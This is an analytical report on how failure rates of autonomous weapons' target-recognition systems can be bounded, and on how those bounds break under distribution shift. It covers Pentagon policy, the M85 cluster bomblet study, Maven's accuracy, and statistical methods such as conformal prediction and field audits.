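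### The Pentagon's directive

American policy on autonomous weapons has avoided a numerical limit on errors. When the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its aim, which was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The word "minimize" doesn't specify how low either has to be before a weapon may enter service. Probability and consequences are also separate quantities, since a smaller warhead reduces the consequences of an error without making it less likely.

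The 2023 revision kept this approach. An official quoted by the Department of Defense described it as "a clarification, not a major change". Among other things, it clarified which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It calls for realistic testing but gives no rate that the tests should demonstrate, just as it gives no rate for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagement.

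The reviewers may have figures in mind when they approve or reject a weapon, and if their decisions were published, outsiders could roughly infer what error rate they accept. But according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Department has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "acceptable" has meant one error in 100 or one in a million, or whether it has meant the same for any two weapons.

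On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. Annual reviews could help if they made officials compare the testing requirements with errors in the field, but they could also make the requirements easier to relax.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the second possibility. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and added that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into a wrongful strike, which could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. A failure probability measured in tests without such an adversary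 would understate the risk of failure when one is present, however many trials the tests included.

### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the directive's review process into law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapons would also have to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The mention of adaptive adversaries is an improvement, because a test with cooperative targets would be hard to defend. But "sufficiently", like "acceptable", sets no numerical limit. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

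The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require weapons to record the data and logic they use to select targets. These records could eventually help establish a failure rate, but, as with soldiers' errors, that would also require a count of all engagements and of what each one hit. Near misses are likely to be more common than wrongful strikes, so recording them would reveal a problem sooner.

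The draft would also prohibit any use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however low the failure rate. Another senator had proposed extending the prohibition to choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee did not do so.

Even a good law would depend on someone monitoring a weapon after it enters service, because without monitoring there is no failure rate from the field to compare with test results. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would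 continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage this. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty.

American targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. An April 2026 revision, described in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor it and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, has argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If there were an agreed limit on misidentification, tests could help settle that disagreement.

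### Mechanical parts and judgements about targets

| Rule | Numerical limit | What counts as a failure | Can testers check it in bulk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered anti-personnel mines, self-destruction | 10% after 30 days | The mine has not blown itself up | Yes, with 29 mines if none fails |
| The same mines, both devices together | 1 in 1,000 after 120 days | The mine still works | Yes, with 2,995 mines if none still works |
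| Detectability of anti-personnel mines | A signal equal to 8 grams of iron | The signal is too weak | Yes, with a metal detector |
| Scattered mines against vehicles | None | The mine outlasts its military purpose | Only against a figure the state picks itself |
| Placing mines against military objectives | None | The mine is not directed at a military objective | No, because it depends on the place |
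| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | None | An unintended engagement | Only for a stated operational profile |

All the numerical limits in the table concern physical properties of a mine. A tester can see whether a mine has self-destructed without making a legal judgement, and the timer runs the same way whether a soldier or a farmer is approaching. A limit on misidentification would be harder to test, because someone has to establish what the target was and the probability of failure changes with who or what passes by.

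Borrowing a number from the mines treaty would therefore be a mistake. The munition in the earlier example meets the treaty's limit of one in 1,000, since its network mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000, but on the road out of town one strike in ten still hits a civilian vehicle. The mines limit applies to each mine once, 120 days after it is laid, whereas the munition can make a new mistake with every vehicle it inspects.

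The treaty's approach works better for the munition's mechanical parts. A rule could require that no more than one munition in 1,000 remain able to attack after a set flight time, or outside a set area. Engineers could test the timer and the cut-off switch 3,000 times on a bench. The rule would limit how many chances the network has to make an error, though it would not make the network more accurate. On a road with only civilian traffic, a munition that inspects 1,000 vehicles has a 63% chance of attacking one of them. If the timer stops it after 100 vehicles, the chance falls to about 10%.

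## What happens to a failure bound when the battlefield differs from the test?

A failure bound holds for the mix of operating conditions from which testers drew their trials. Even a mechanical device can fail much more often in other conditions. One cluster bomblet with a self-destruct fuse left about 1% duds on a Norwegian test range and about 10% at sites in Lebanon. Much more can change between testing and use for a munition that has to recognise vehicles as well as fly.

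### New appearances, changed proportions, changed meaning

If snow covers the road or shellfire tears the turret off a tank, the network receives images unlike any in the test, although the right answer for each vehicle stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this covariate shift and give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The system itself can also cause the shift, for example when a camera starts to blur, its mounting wears until it vibrates, or one program works in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit.

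Designers usually state the conditions in which a system should work, and Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume its safety guarantees hold outside them. The system may also fail within those conditions if its training data contained too few examples of something rare. A driverless car built for Europe may misread a rare European traffic sign for this reason, even though the sign, unlike a Chinese one, falls within the stated conditions. Similarly, a reviewer who restricts the munition to one country's roads still can't assume it will recognise that country's rare vehicles.

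The proportions of military and civilian vehicles can also change while each kind looks just as it did in the test. Statisticians call this label shift. If a town empties, traffic on the supply road can go within a day from half military to roughly 99% civilian, like traffic on the road out of town.

Finally, an image can stay the same while its meaning changes, as in the ICRC's example of a requisitioned vehicle. Suppose an army requisitions farm lorries, and its opponent adds them to the munition's target list after finding that 95 in 100 such lorries on the supply road carry soldiers. The army then returns most of them, until only 20 in 100 carry soldiers. The lorries look the same and the network labels them as before, so comparing images could not reveal the change, but the share of strikes on them that hit civilians rises from 5% to 80%.

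Something similar may have happened at the school in Minab. According to Air Force Times, the school was inside the Revolutionary Guard's compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the American coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Pentagon had not given an official explanation when the article appeared.

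### How far the failure probability can move

Let λ_test and λ_field be the weapon's failure probabilities under the test profile and the field profile. To allow for changes of meaning, each situation in a profile has to include the right answer as well as the image. The total variation distance between the profiles is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of situations, *A*:

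$$d_{TV}=\max_A\,\left|P_{\text{field}}(A)-P_{\text{test}}(A)\right|$$

The situations in which the weapon fails form one such set, so

$$\lambda_{\text{field}}\le\lambda_{\text{test}}+d_{TV}$$

The inequality always holds if the weapon itself has not changed, but it is a very loose limit on rare failures. Between the supply road and the road out of town, the civilian share of traffic rises from 50% to 99%, so the distance is 0.49. Under the inequality, the munition could therefore mislabel almost half of all vehicles on the second road. The actual rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.99 mislabeled civilian vehicles per 1,000 vehicles inspected.

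A tighter limit comes from the density ratio, which compares how likely each situation is in the field with how likely it was in the test. If no situation is more than *M* times as likely in the field, then no failure contributes more than *M* times as much to the total, and

$$\lambda_{\text{field}}\le M\,\lambda_{\text{test}}$$

For the vehicles on the two roads, *M* is 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and the rate of mislabelled civilian vehicles rises by exactly that factor.

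But the share of engagements that are misidentifications rises from 1 in 901 to 1 in 10, a factor of about 89. The two results agree, because the ratio for a rate per engagement must be calculated over engagements. Civilian vehicles make up 0.11% of what the munition strikes on the supply road and 9.9% on the other. A reviewer who concluded from the traffic that the error rate could at most double would have used the wrong profile.

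When *M* is known, multiplying the failure bound by it leaves the confidence level unchanged. If tests support a bound of one in a million with 95% confidence and *M* is 2, they also support a bound of two in a million in the field with the same confidence. But *M* is infinite if the field contains anything that the test left out. CHANCE describes a radio link that testers had tried with only two aircraft. With four, the usual number on a mission, a fault they had never seen occurred frequently. No number of trials with two aircraft could have bounded the fault's rate with four.

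### One unfamiliar input in a thousand

The way round an infinite ratio is to treat unfamiliar situations separately. Let *u* be the share of field engagements that are more than *M* times as likely as in the test, including those that the test never contained, and let *e* be the failure rate on them. Then

$$\lambda_{\text{field}}\le M\,\lambda_{\text{test}}+u\,e$$

Suppose a weapon misidentifies one target in a million under familiar conditions. In the field, one engagement in 1,000 involves something unfamiliar, and the weapon errs on a tenth of those. Its overall rate is

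$$0.999\times 0.000001+0.001\times 0.1\approx 0.000101$$

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the tested rate. The unfamiliar thousandth of engagements causes 99% of the misidentifications. If the developers had spent years reducing the familiar rate to one in a billion, the overall rate would have fallen by only 1%. To keep the total at two in a million, they would have to cut the unfamiliar share to one engagement in 100,000, or the error rate on it to one in 1,000.

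Nobody knows *e* in advance, because testers can measure it only on inputs they have, and an input they have tested is no longer unfamiliar. A cautious reviewer would set *e* to 1, which gives a bound of about one in 1,000 here. The bound then depends almost entirely on *u*.

Measuring *u* takes as much data as the original test. If one field situation in a million is unfamiliar, a sample of 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of including one. To show with 95% confidence that the unfamiliar share is below one in a million, observers need 3.0 million independent field situations with nothing unfamiliar among them. They also have to be able to recognise unfamiliar situations, and the traffic would probably change again before they finished.

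For common vehicles, a rough estimate of the density ratio is enough. If the civilian share rises from 50% to 50.0001%, the number of mislabelled civilian vehicles grows by a factor of only 1.000002, so there is no need to confirm that the proportions agree to within one in a million. Doing so would take even more data, since the sampling error of a share near 50% does not shrink to one in a million until about 250 billion observations. The millions of observations are needed only to rule out rare new vehicles.

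Both measures also treat a slight change in an image as a complete one. If every field image were a shade darker than every test image, no image would occur in both profiles. The total variation distance would be 1 and the density ratio infinite, although a person might not notice the difference. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far each part of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) use it to bound the extra loss (a numerical score for bad outcomes) that a trained system suffers in new conditions. For ordinary training, their bound grows in proportion to the distance, and they give an example in which no better bound is possible.

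Their result requires a loss that changes gradually with the input. A misidentification is all or nothing, and a small change in shade can switch the network's answer from "bus" to "troop carrier", so the limit doesn't apply to misidentifications directly. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work for the more general point that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible with no information about the shift beyond the training sample. Someone has to know at least how large the shift might be, or in what direction.

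### The M85 in Lebanon

The clearest measured case is the mechanical fuse of the M85, a bomblet that Israel Military Industries designed to leave fewer duds than older American types. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and opens several hundred metres above the ground. The shell's spin throws the bomblets outwards and arms each one by moving a small slide inside its fuse. The bomblet should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a burning delay should set off the same detonator a few seconds later.

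Many states that stocked the M85 claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared such figures with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. The teams searched the surface and then the top 20 centimetres of soil, and used the remains of the shells to work out how many had opened there. At three sites the evidence was good enough to calculate a failure rate.

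| Where | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian range, 2006, smaller propellant charge | 128 | 6,272 | 58 | 0.9% |
| Norwegian range, 2006, larger propellant charge | 64 | 3,136 | 46 | 1.5% |
| Lebanon, first site | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | 10% |
| Lebanon, second site | 3 | 147 | 17 | 12% |
| Lebanon, third site | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12% |

The Norwegian test was large for a weapons test, with 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets. That is a dud rate of 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 1.3% if the bomblets failed independently. At a rate of 1.3%, the 392 bomblets at the three Lebanese sites would have left about five duds. The teams found at least 42, about eight times as many, even though the interval was correct for the test range.

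King and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Teams searched these sites because somebody had reported duds there, so a shell that left none would never have entered the sample. At a true dud rate of 1%, about 61% of shells would leave none. This selection inflates the average dud rate, but it can hardly account for the whole gap. If bomblets failed independently at 1%, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Another clearance organisation estimated a rate of 1.5–3% at a further site, though it expected a fuller search to find more duds.

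King and colleagues also left out every shell that failed to open properly. Three such shells at the third site left 43 more duds, which would bring the site's dud rate to 25%. Excluding them makes sense for an engineer assessing the bomblet, but a farmer returning to the field has to deal with all 49 duds.

Soft ground probably does not explain why Lebanon was so much worse. A bomblet that lands in mud may not hit hard enough to explode, but the ground at these sites was mostly stony. The weather was also good, and the gun crews were professionals who were not under fire. King and colleagues found some bomblets that had jammed as they left the shell and others damaged by fragments when a neighbouring bomblet exploded. The Norwegian results show that a larger propellant charge, which spins the shell faster, produces more duds, and some longer-barrelled guns can fire a larger charge than the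 Norwegians could. None of this fully accounts for a tenfold difference, so nobody could have corrected the test figure in advance by adjusting for a known cause.

The range also left the bomblet's self-destruct device almost untested. On flat, hard gravel the impact fuse nearly always worked, so the device was needed only 35 times. It failed nine times, which means its failure rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 43%. Because the device was so rarely needed, even a high failure rate would hardly have affected the overall result. If soft ground made the impact fuse fail on a tenth of the armed bomblets, and the self-destruct device still failed 9 times in 35, the total dud rate would be about 3.6%, more than three times the test figure.

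The study informed the talks that led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, republished it unchanged after Lithuania left the Convention. The organisation's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects claims that any manufacturer can achieve a 1% dud rate in combat.

### Target recognition in unfamiliar conditions

In 2021 an American general, Daniel Simpson, described a test of an experimental Air Force program that recognises missiles. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When the testers gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's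 *Radar Sweep* carried it in December 2021.

The program was 90% confident in its answers under the new conditions but only 25% accurate, though people often retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the old conditions and didn't say how many trials there were. The episode is still worrying, because the program's confidence stayed high when its accuracy was low. A rule that the munition may dive only when its network is 90% confident would have given no protection.

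The researcher Missy Cummings told Defense One that such failures arise when too much of the training data comes from one vantage point. Carmakers can fix this by photographing more pedestrians from more angles, but the images an air force most needs, those of Russian or Chinese missiles, are among the hardest to get.

Maven, an American system that marks possible targets on satellite and drone images for human analysts, has had similar trouble. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, says that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts in an Army corps. Its training data was mostly desert scenes. According to Air Force Times, the same Bloomberg report put Maven's accuracy below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about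 the project, mentions trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, though the 30% figure is not specific to snow.

These percentages combine missed targets with misidentified ones, so they can't be converted into a misidentification rate. But missed targets alone can raise that rate. Suppose snow reduces the share of military vehicles that the munition's network recognises from 90% to 30%, while the network still mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military. On the supply road, misidentifications rise from 1 in 901 engagements to 1 in 301. On the road out of town, they rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4. The rate rises because the munition makes fewer valid strikes, while the network remains just as likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

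Maven has changed a great deal since those tests. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. It also says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but that assessment was about how few people a targeting team needed, and CSIS gives no accuracy figure. More recent evidence from Ukraine is equally thin. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company makes semi-autonomous drones there, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He didn't describe a test, and he was talking about missed targets.

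### When the enemy chooses what the weapon sees

The inequalities above assume that a field profile exists, even if nobody knows it. That assumption is doubtful when the enemy reacts to the munition, even without trying to deceive the network. Suppose the munition is destroying troop carriers on the supply road, and the enemy responds by moving nine-tenths of its military traffic into ordinary lorries. Of every 1,000 vehicles, 50 are now troop carriers, 450 are lorries carrying soldiers, and 500 are civilian. If the network mislabels lorries as rarely as it does other civilian-looking vehicles, misidentifications rise from 1 in 901 engagements to about 1 in 92, and the tested error rate no longer applies.

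An enemy who wants to deceive the network can use camouflage, decoys or specially printed patterns, and can repeat whatever works. It is unclear what a failure bound of "one in a million" would mean against such an enemy.

The failure probability could mean the highest probability over everything the enemy is able to do. For a network that always gives the same answer to the same image, this worst case is usually either 0 or 1. If the enemy can find and apply a paint scheme that reliably makes a bus look like a troop carrier, the probability is 1, and testing the network on 3.0 million ordinary buses would not change that.

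The worst-case failure rate can be lower if the randomness comes from the weapon rather than from the traffic. Suppose the munition picks one of ten networks at random before each decision, and no paint scheme fools more than one of them. Then no scheme works more than one time in ten, whatever the enemy knows. But lowering that rate to one in a million would take a million networks with no weakness in common. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, so there is little reason to expect even ten such networks.

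Alternatively, the probability could express a belief about the enemy. A commander might think there is a 1% chance that the enemy has found such a scheme and, if it has, expect to meet it in one engagement in ten. That adds one misidentification per 1,000 engagements to the expected rate. This figure comes from intelligence reports and judgement, not from tests of the munition. It is also an average that no actual campaign would match, because the scheme would either never appear or cause misidentifications in a tenth of engagements.

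A good record no longer predicts a weapon's reliability once the enemy finds a weakness to exploit. After 10,000 engagements without a misidentification, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the misidentification rate, at 95% confidence. But the enemy has been watching those engagements for a weakness, and the next one may have a different profile as a result. The bound doesn't account for the enemy's choice of tactics, whatever confidence level is used.

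Testers can still make a limited claim by treating each attempt at deception as a trial. Suppose 29 independent teams each spend a month trying to fool the munition, with the knowledge and materials an enemy might have, and none succeeds. By the zero-failure formula, testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one such team in ten would succeed. This bound is meaningful, but it applies to teams rather than engagements. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3.0 million teams, all unsuccessful, and a real enemy may have more than a month.

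### What happens to a proof

A failure bound based on testing can fail if the battlefield presents inputs in different proportions than the test did. A proof that covers every input in a stated set *X* still holds however often each input occurs, even if an enemy chooses the inputs, as long as they are all in *X*.

The share of inputs outside *X* can change. For the drone's collision-avoidance network, suppose that 0.1% of inputs were outside the proved region during trials, but 2% are outside it in a new area where other aircraft fly faster. The bound on the failure probability then rises from 0.1% to 2%, if the proof's assumptions still hold. Unlike a bound from testing, the proof comes with a list of limits, so the drone can detect inputs outside the region by comparing five numbers with their limits. This is one form of the monitoring discussed in the next section.

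Almost any shift in conditions takes the munition's camera images outside *X*. The broadest of the image proofs described earlier covered changes of up to 8 parts in 255 to each pixel, but snow on a dark road changes many pixels by more than 100. An enemy can also use paint to change pixels by well over 8.

A faulty sensor or a software error can take a system outside its proof even when the proof covers the real situation. One ACAS Xu property applies when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. An aircraft 500 metres (1,640 feet) away is within that range. But if a software error supplies the distance in metres, the network receives 500 as its input, and the proof of that property no longer covers its answer.

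A change of meaning is the most harmful kind, because the proof remains mathematically valid and still applies to the image. In the example of the requisitioned lorries, developers might have proved that the network labels an image of a certain lorry as military even if every pixel changes slightly. Once the army has returned the lorry to its owner, the correct label is civilian, but the proof still guarantees that the network will label it as military.

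## Can a failure bound be made to hold under distribution shift?

A failure bound can hold in new conditions only if something links those conditions to the test. When the army returned its requisitioned lorries, the images stayed the same but their correct labels changed, so no calculation on the old test results and the new images could have corrected the bound.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if developers know every test image with its right answer and every field image without one, they can work out an arbitrary network's accuracy in the field only if some further assumption determines the right answers for the field images.

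Two reasonable assumptions can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose half the lorries in a test are military. Canvas covers 80% of the military lorries and 20% of the civilian ones, and the network labels every covered lorry as military, so one strike in five hits a civilian lorry. In the field, the share of covered lorries falls from 50% to 32%.

- Under covariate shift, covered lorries have become rarer, but four in five of them are still military. One strike in five is still wrong.
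- Under label shift, the army has withdrawn many of its lorries, but each kind looks as it did before. Only 20% of the lorries are now military, and half the strikes hit civilian ones.

The field images fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues show that any method that gives the right error rate under one explanation must give a wrong rate under the other.

Developers can still estimate a network's accuracy in the field without labelling new images. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test images scoring below it equals the network's error rate on the test. The share of field images scoring below that threshold is then the estimated error rate. On standard datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method would probably have failed on the Air Force's missile recogniser, whose confidence scores stayed high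 while most of its answers were wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, start by assuming a particular connection between test and field, then work out when test data are enough, when developers also need unlabelled field data, and when they need labelled field data. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) assumes that some simple rule gives the right answers in both test and field. The returned lorries break that assumption, because no rule based on images alone can be right both before and after their return. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends that anyone deploying a system first state the connection they assume, which would be a sensible requirement for a weapon's approval file.

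### Reweighting the test results

If developers know how the mix of images has changed, they can give more weight to test results on images that are more common in the field than in the test. The best-known way to do this builds on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability.

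1. Developers run the network on 99 labelled images that it did not train on. They give each image an error score, such as one minus the network's score for the right answer.
2. They put the 99 error scores in order. For a 90% guarantee, the 90th smallest is the threshold.
3. For a new image, the program computes the error score that each possible answer would have if it were right, and lists every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

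If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its true error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however good or bad the network is.

The munition could dive only when its list contains "military" and nothing else. Developers would need at least 999,999 labelled images to limit the chance of a wrong list to one in a million per vehicle inspected. With fewer images, the list would have to include every possible answer, and the munition would never dive.

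That is fewer than the 3.0 million trials in the zero-failure formula because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of test images the developers might have collected, and the set they did collect may give a worse result. The guarantee is also an average over vehicles, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* warns that overall success need not mean success for each class. A munition can meet a 99% guarantee and still be wrong about every ambulance if ambulances make up less than 1% of the traffic.

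*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to changed conditions. Each test image gets a weight *w*, which is its probability density in the field divided by its density in the test. The threshold is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, counting the new image's own weight as a precaution as if that image had the highest score.

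The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of measurements. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, though it varied more between trials.

It varied more because unequal weights make a test behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of images is

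$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose heavy dust appears in one test image in 1,000 but in half of all field images. Among 10,000 test images, about 10 are dusty and get a weight of 500 each, while the rest get about 0.5. The formula gives an effective size of 40. Developers can instead discard clear images at random until half of those left are dusty, which leaves about 20 images. If the network made no mistakes on these, the 95% confidence bound would be 14%.

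*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that how good the guarantee is for one particular test set depends less on the largest weight than on how much the weights vary overall and on their average over the part of the field where they are highest. A few extreme weights on very rare images may therefore weaken the guarantee only a little, provided the developers know the weights.

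Weighting test images by density ratios seldom makes a failure bound hold in the field. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls estimating these ratios in high dimensions an ill-posed problem and notes that the estimation error nullifies the guarantee. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) reports that the method can fail dramatically even when the test and field distributions differ little overall, because a few images with enormous weights can shift the threshold substantially. The paper proposes capping the weights to make the estimate more stable. But the cap affects images that have become far more common in the field, and a reviewer should worry most about those images.

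Label shift is easier to correct for. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, applies the same weighting with one ratio per class instead of one per image. The munition needs only two ratios, which observers can estimate by counting the military and civilian vehicles on the road. This works as long as each kind of vehicle still looks as it did in the test.

### Guaranteeing the worst case nearby

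A robust bound does not require weights. Developers choose a radius *r* and a way to measure the distance between two profiles, then bound the failure rate for every field profile within *r* of the test profile. With total variation distance and a radius of 1%, the bound stays slightly above 1% even when the tested failure rate is close to zero.

Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold to allow for the worst shift within the radius, which makes the lists longer. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several versions on photographs with added corruption. Ordinary conformal prediction failed under every shift. The most robust version kept its guarantee under the two mildest levels of corruption, and its median list length was 6.8 out of 1,000 possible answers. As the corruption grew, a fixed radius eventually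 became too small, and a larger one lengthened the lists. A munition should not dive if its list includes both "bus" and "troop carrier", so a large enough radius keeps it from attacking anything.

It is hard to say who should set the radius, because nobody can know it without prior knowledge, as Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *When Environments Shift*. They reduce the problem by assuming that conditions depend on something the system can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model trained on data from several environments then produces artificial data for the current conditions. The radius has to cover only the gap between the artificial data and reality, which should be smaller than the gap between the old test and the field.

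The researchers simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. They trained the generative model on five environments and tested the planner on those and five others, with a 90% target for its predictions. A planner that relied on one fixed set of data often hit the obstacles when it could not correct its course. Using artificial data without the robust margin still led to some collisions. With the margin added, the vehicle was safe almost every time, and its predictions met the 90% target in all ten environments.

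To set the radius, Rahaman and colleagues measured the gap on a few trajectories from the new environment or, where they had none, on data from the most similar known environments. Someone could do the same for the munition when dust or the hour of day changes. But a target of 90% needed only 500 to 1,000 artificial samples at each step, whereas a failure rate of one in a million would need at least a million, by the earlier argument, and an equally fine estimate of the radius. Rahaman and colleagues also leave shifts caused by other agents reacting to the vehicle for future work, and an enemy reacts to the munition constantly.

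### Checking a sample in the field

Labelled samples from the field remove the need to know how conditions have changed. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) shows how this works for electricity grids. Operators need to know whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line. A full calculation for every possible loss takes too long, so they use a quick approximation to decide which losses look harmless enough to skip.

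Each time the grid's settings change, Manoharan's program draws a random sample of the possible losses and runs the full calculation on those. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method to estimate how reliable the approximation currently is, then runs the full calculation on any losses too risky to leave to the approximation. The guarantee holds under any shift because the sample comes from current conditions. If the approximation gets worse, the program does more full calculations.

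On a grid with 1,354 nodes, the operator would accept overloads in up to 15% of the cases where the full calculation was skipped. After a shift, the overload rate in those cases was 67.1% with a threshold based on historical data and 1.1% with the audited version, which still avoided more than half of the full calculations. On a smaller grid, where a new controller that minimised costs caused the shift, the rates were 16.6% and 4.3%, but the audited version had to run the full calculation in 84% of cases.

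The zero-failure formula gives the minimum number of cases to audit, all of which must pass. Bounding the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 checks, but bounding it at one in a million with 95% confidence takes 3.0 million. When there are fewer cases than the audit requires, Manoharan's program checks them all, which for the munition would mean a person confirming every target.

A unit could still use a smaller audit to detect a very high error rate quickly, though not to confirm a very low one. Suppose it flies the munition over the road with the warhead disabled and finds out what each vehicle the network chose really was. If 299 choices are all correct, the current misidentification rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever has changed since the original test. On the road out of town, the network chooses about ten vehicles in every 1,000, so the unit would have to watch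 about 30,000 vehicles to get 299 choices. But one choice in ten is wrong there, so 29 choices would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

Manoharan's two main assumptions, a random sample and a correct verifier, are hard to meet in combat. A patrol can stop only the vehicles it can reach, and after a strike, investigators tend to go where somebody has reported a problem, as the clearance teams in Lebanon did. As a verifier, a full power-flow calculation settles whether a power line would overload, but an officer who looks at the munition's own video may make the same mistake as the network.

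An audit also goes out of date. If the unit repeated it daily for 30 days, it would need 637 correct choices a day instead of 299 to be 95% confident in all the results. Even then, an enemy who notices the unarmed flights could wait until they stop before using decoys.

### Declining to act on doubtful images

The munition can also be programmed not to attack when an image is too unlike the training data. Out-of-distribution detection measures this difference by giving each input a score. Garg and colleagues describe detectors that use the network's confidence and others that model what normal data look like.

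Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a system should do immediately after an alert and how engineers will then assess and fix the problem. The immediate response is simpler for the munition than for a driverless car on a motorway, because the munition does not have to dive.

In the previous section's example, unfamiliar situations added 100 misidentifications per million engagements. To reduce these to one per million, a detector would have to catch 99% of the unfamiliar situations. Testers could support that figure with 299 unfamiliar cases if the detector caught them all. But the cases would have to be typical of the unfamiliar situations that will arise in battle, and if testers could collect such a sample, they could train the network on it instead.

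Selective prediction is a more general form of refusal, in which a program acts only when a confidence score is high enough. Its performance has two parts: precision, the share of its actions that are correct, and coverage, the share of cases in which it acts. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much data it takes to certify that precision is at least 90%.

To have an 80% chance of passing, a program with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 test cases in which it acts. If it must pass separately for each of 50 groups, it needs 450 such cases per group, or 13,407 per group if its true error rate is 9%, which is close to the limit. A reviewer who wants separate bounds for every road and type of vehicle would see the number of required cases grow just as rapidly.

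Priye and colleagues then changed the conditions for programs that classify typed requests to a virtual assistant. In one experiment, they raised the share of requests outside the program's scope to 30%. In another, they kept the requests the same but turned some of the confident, correct answers into errors. This change, a conditional shift, resembles what happened when the army returned its lorries.

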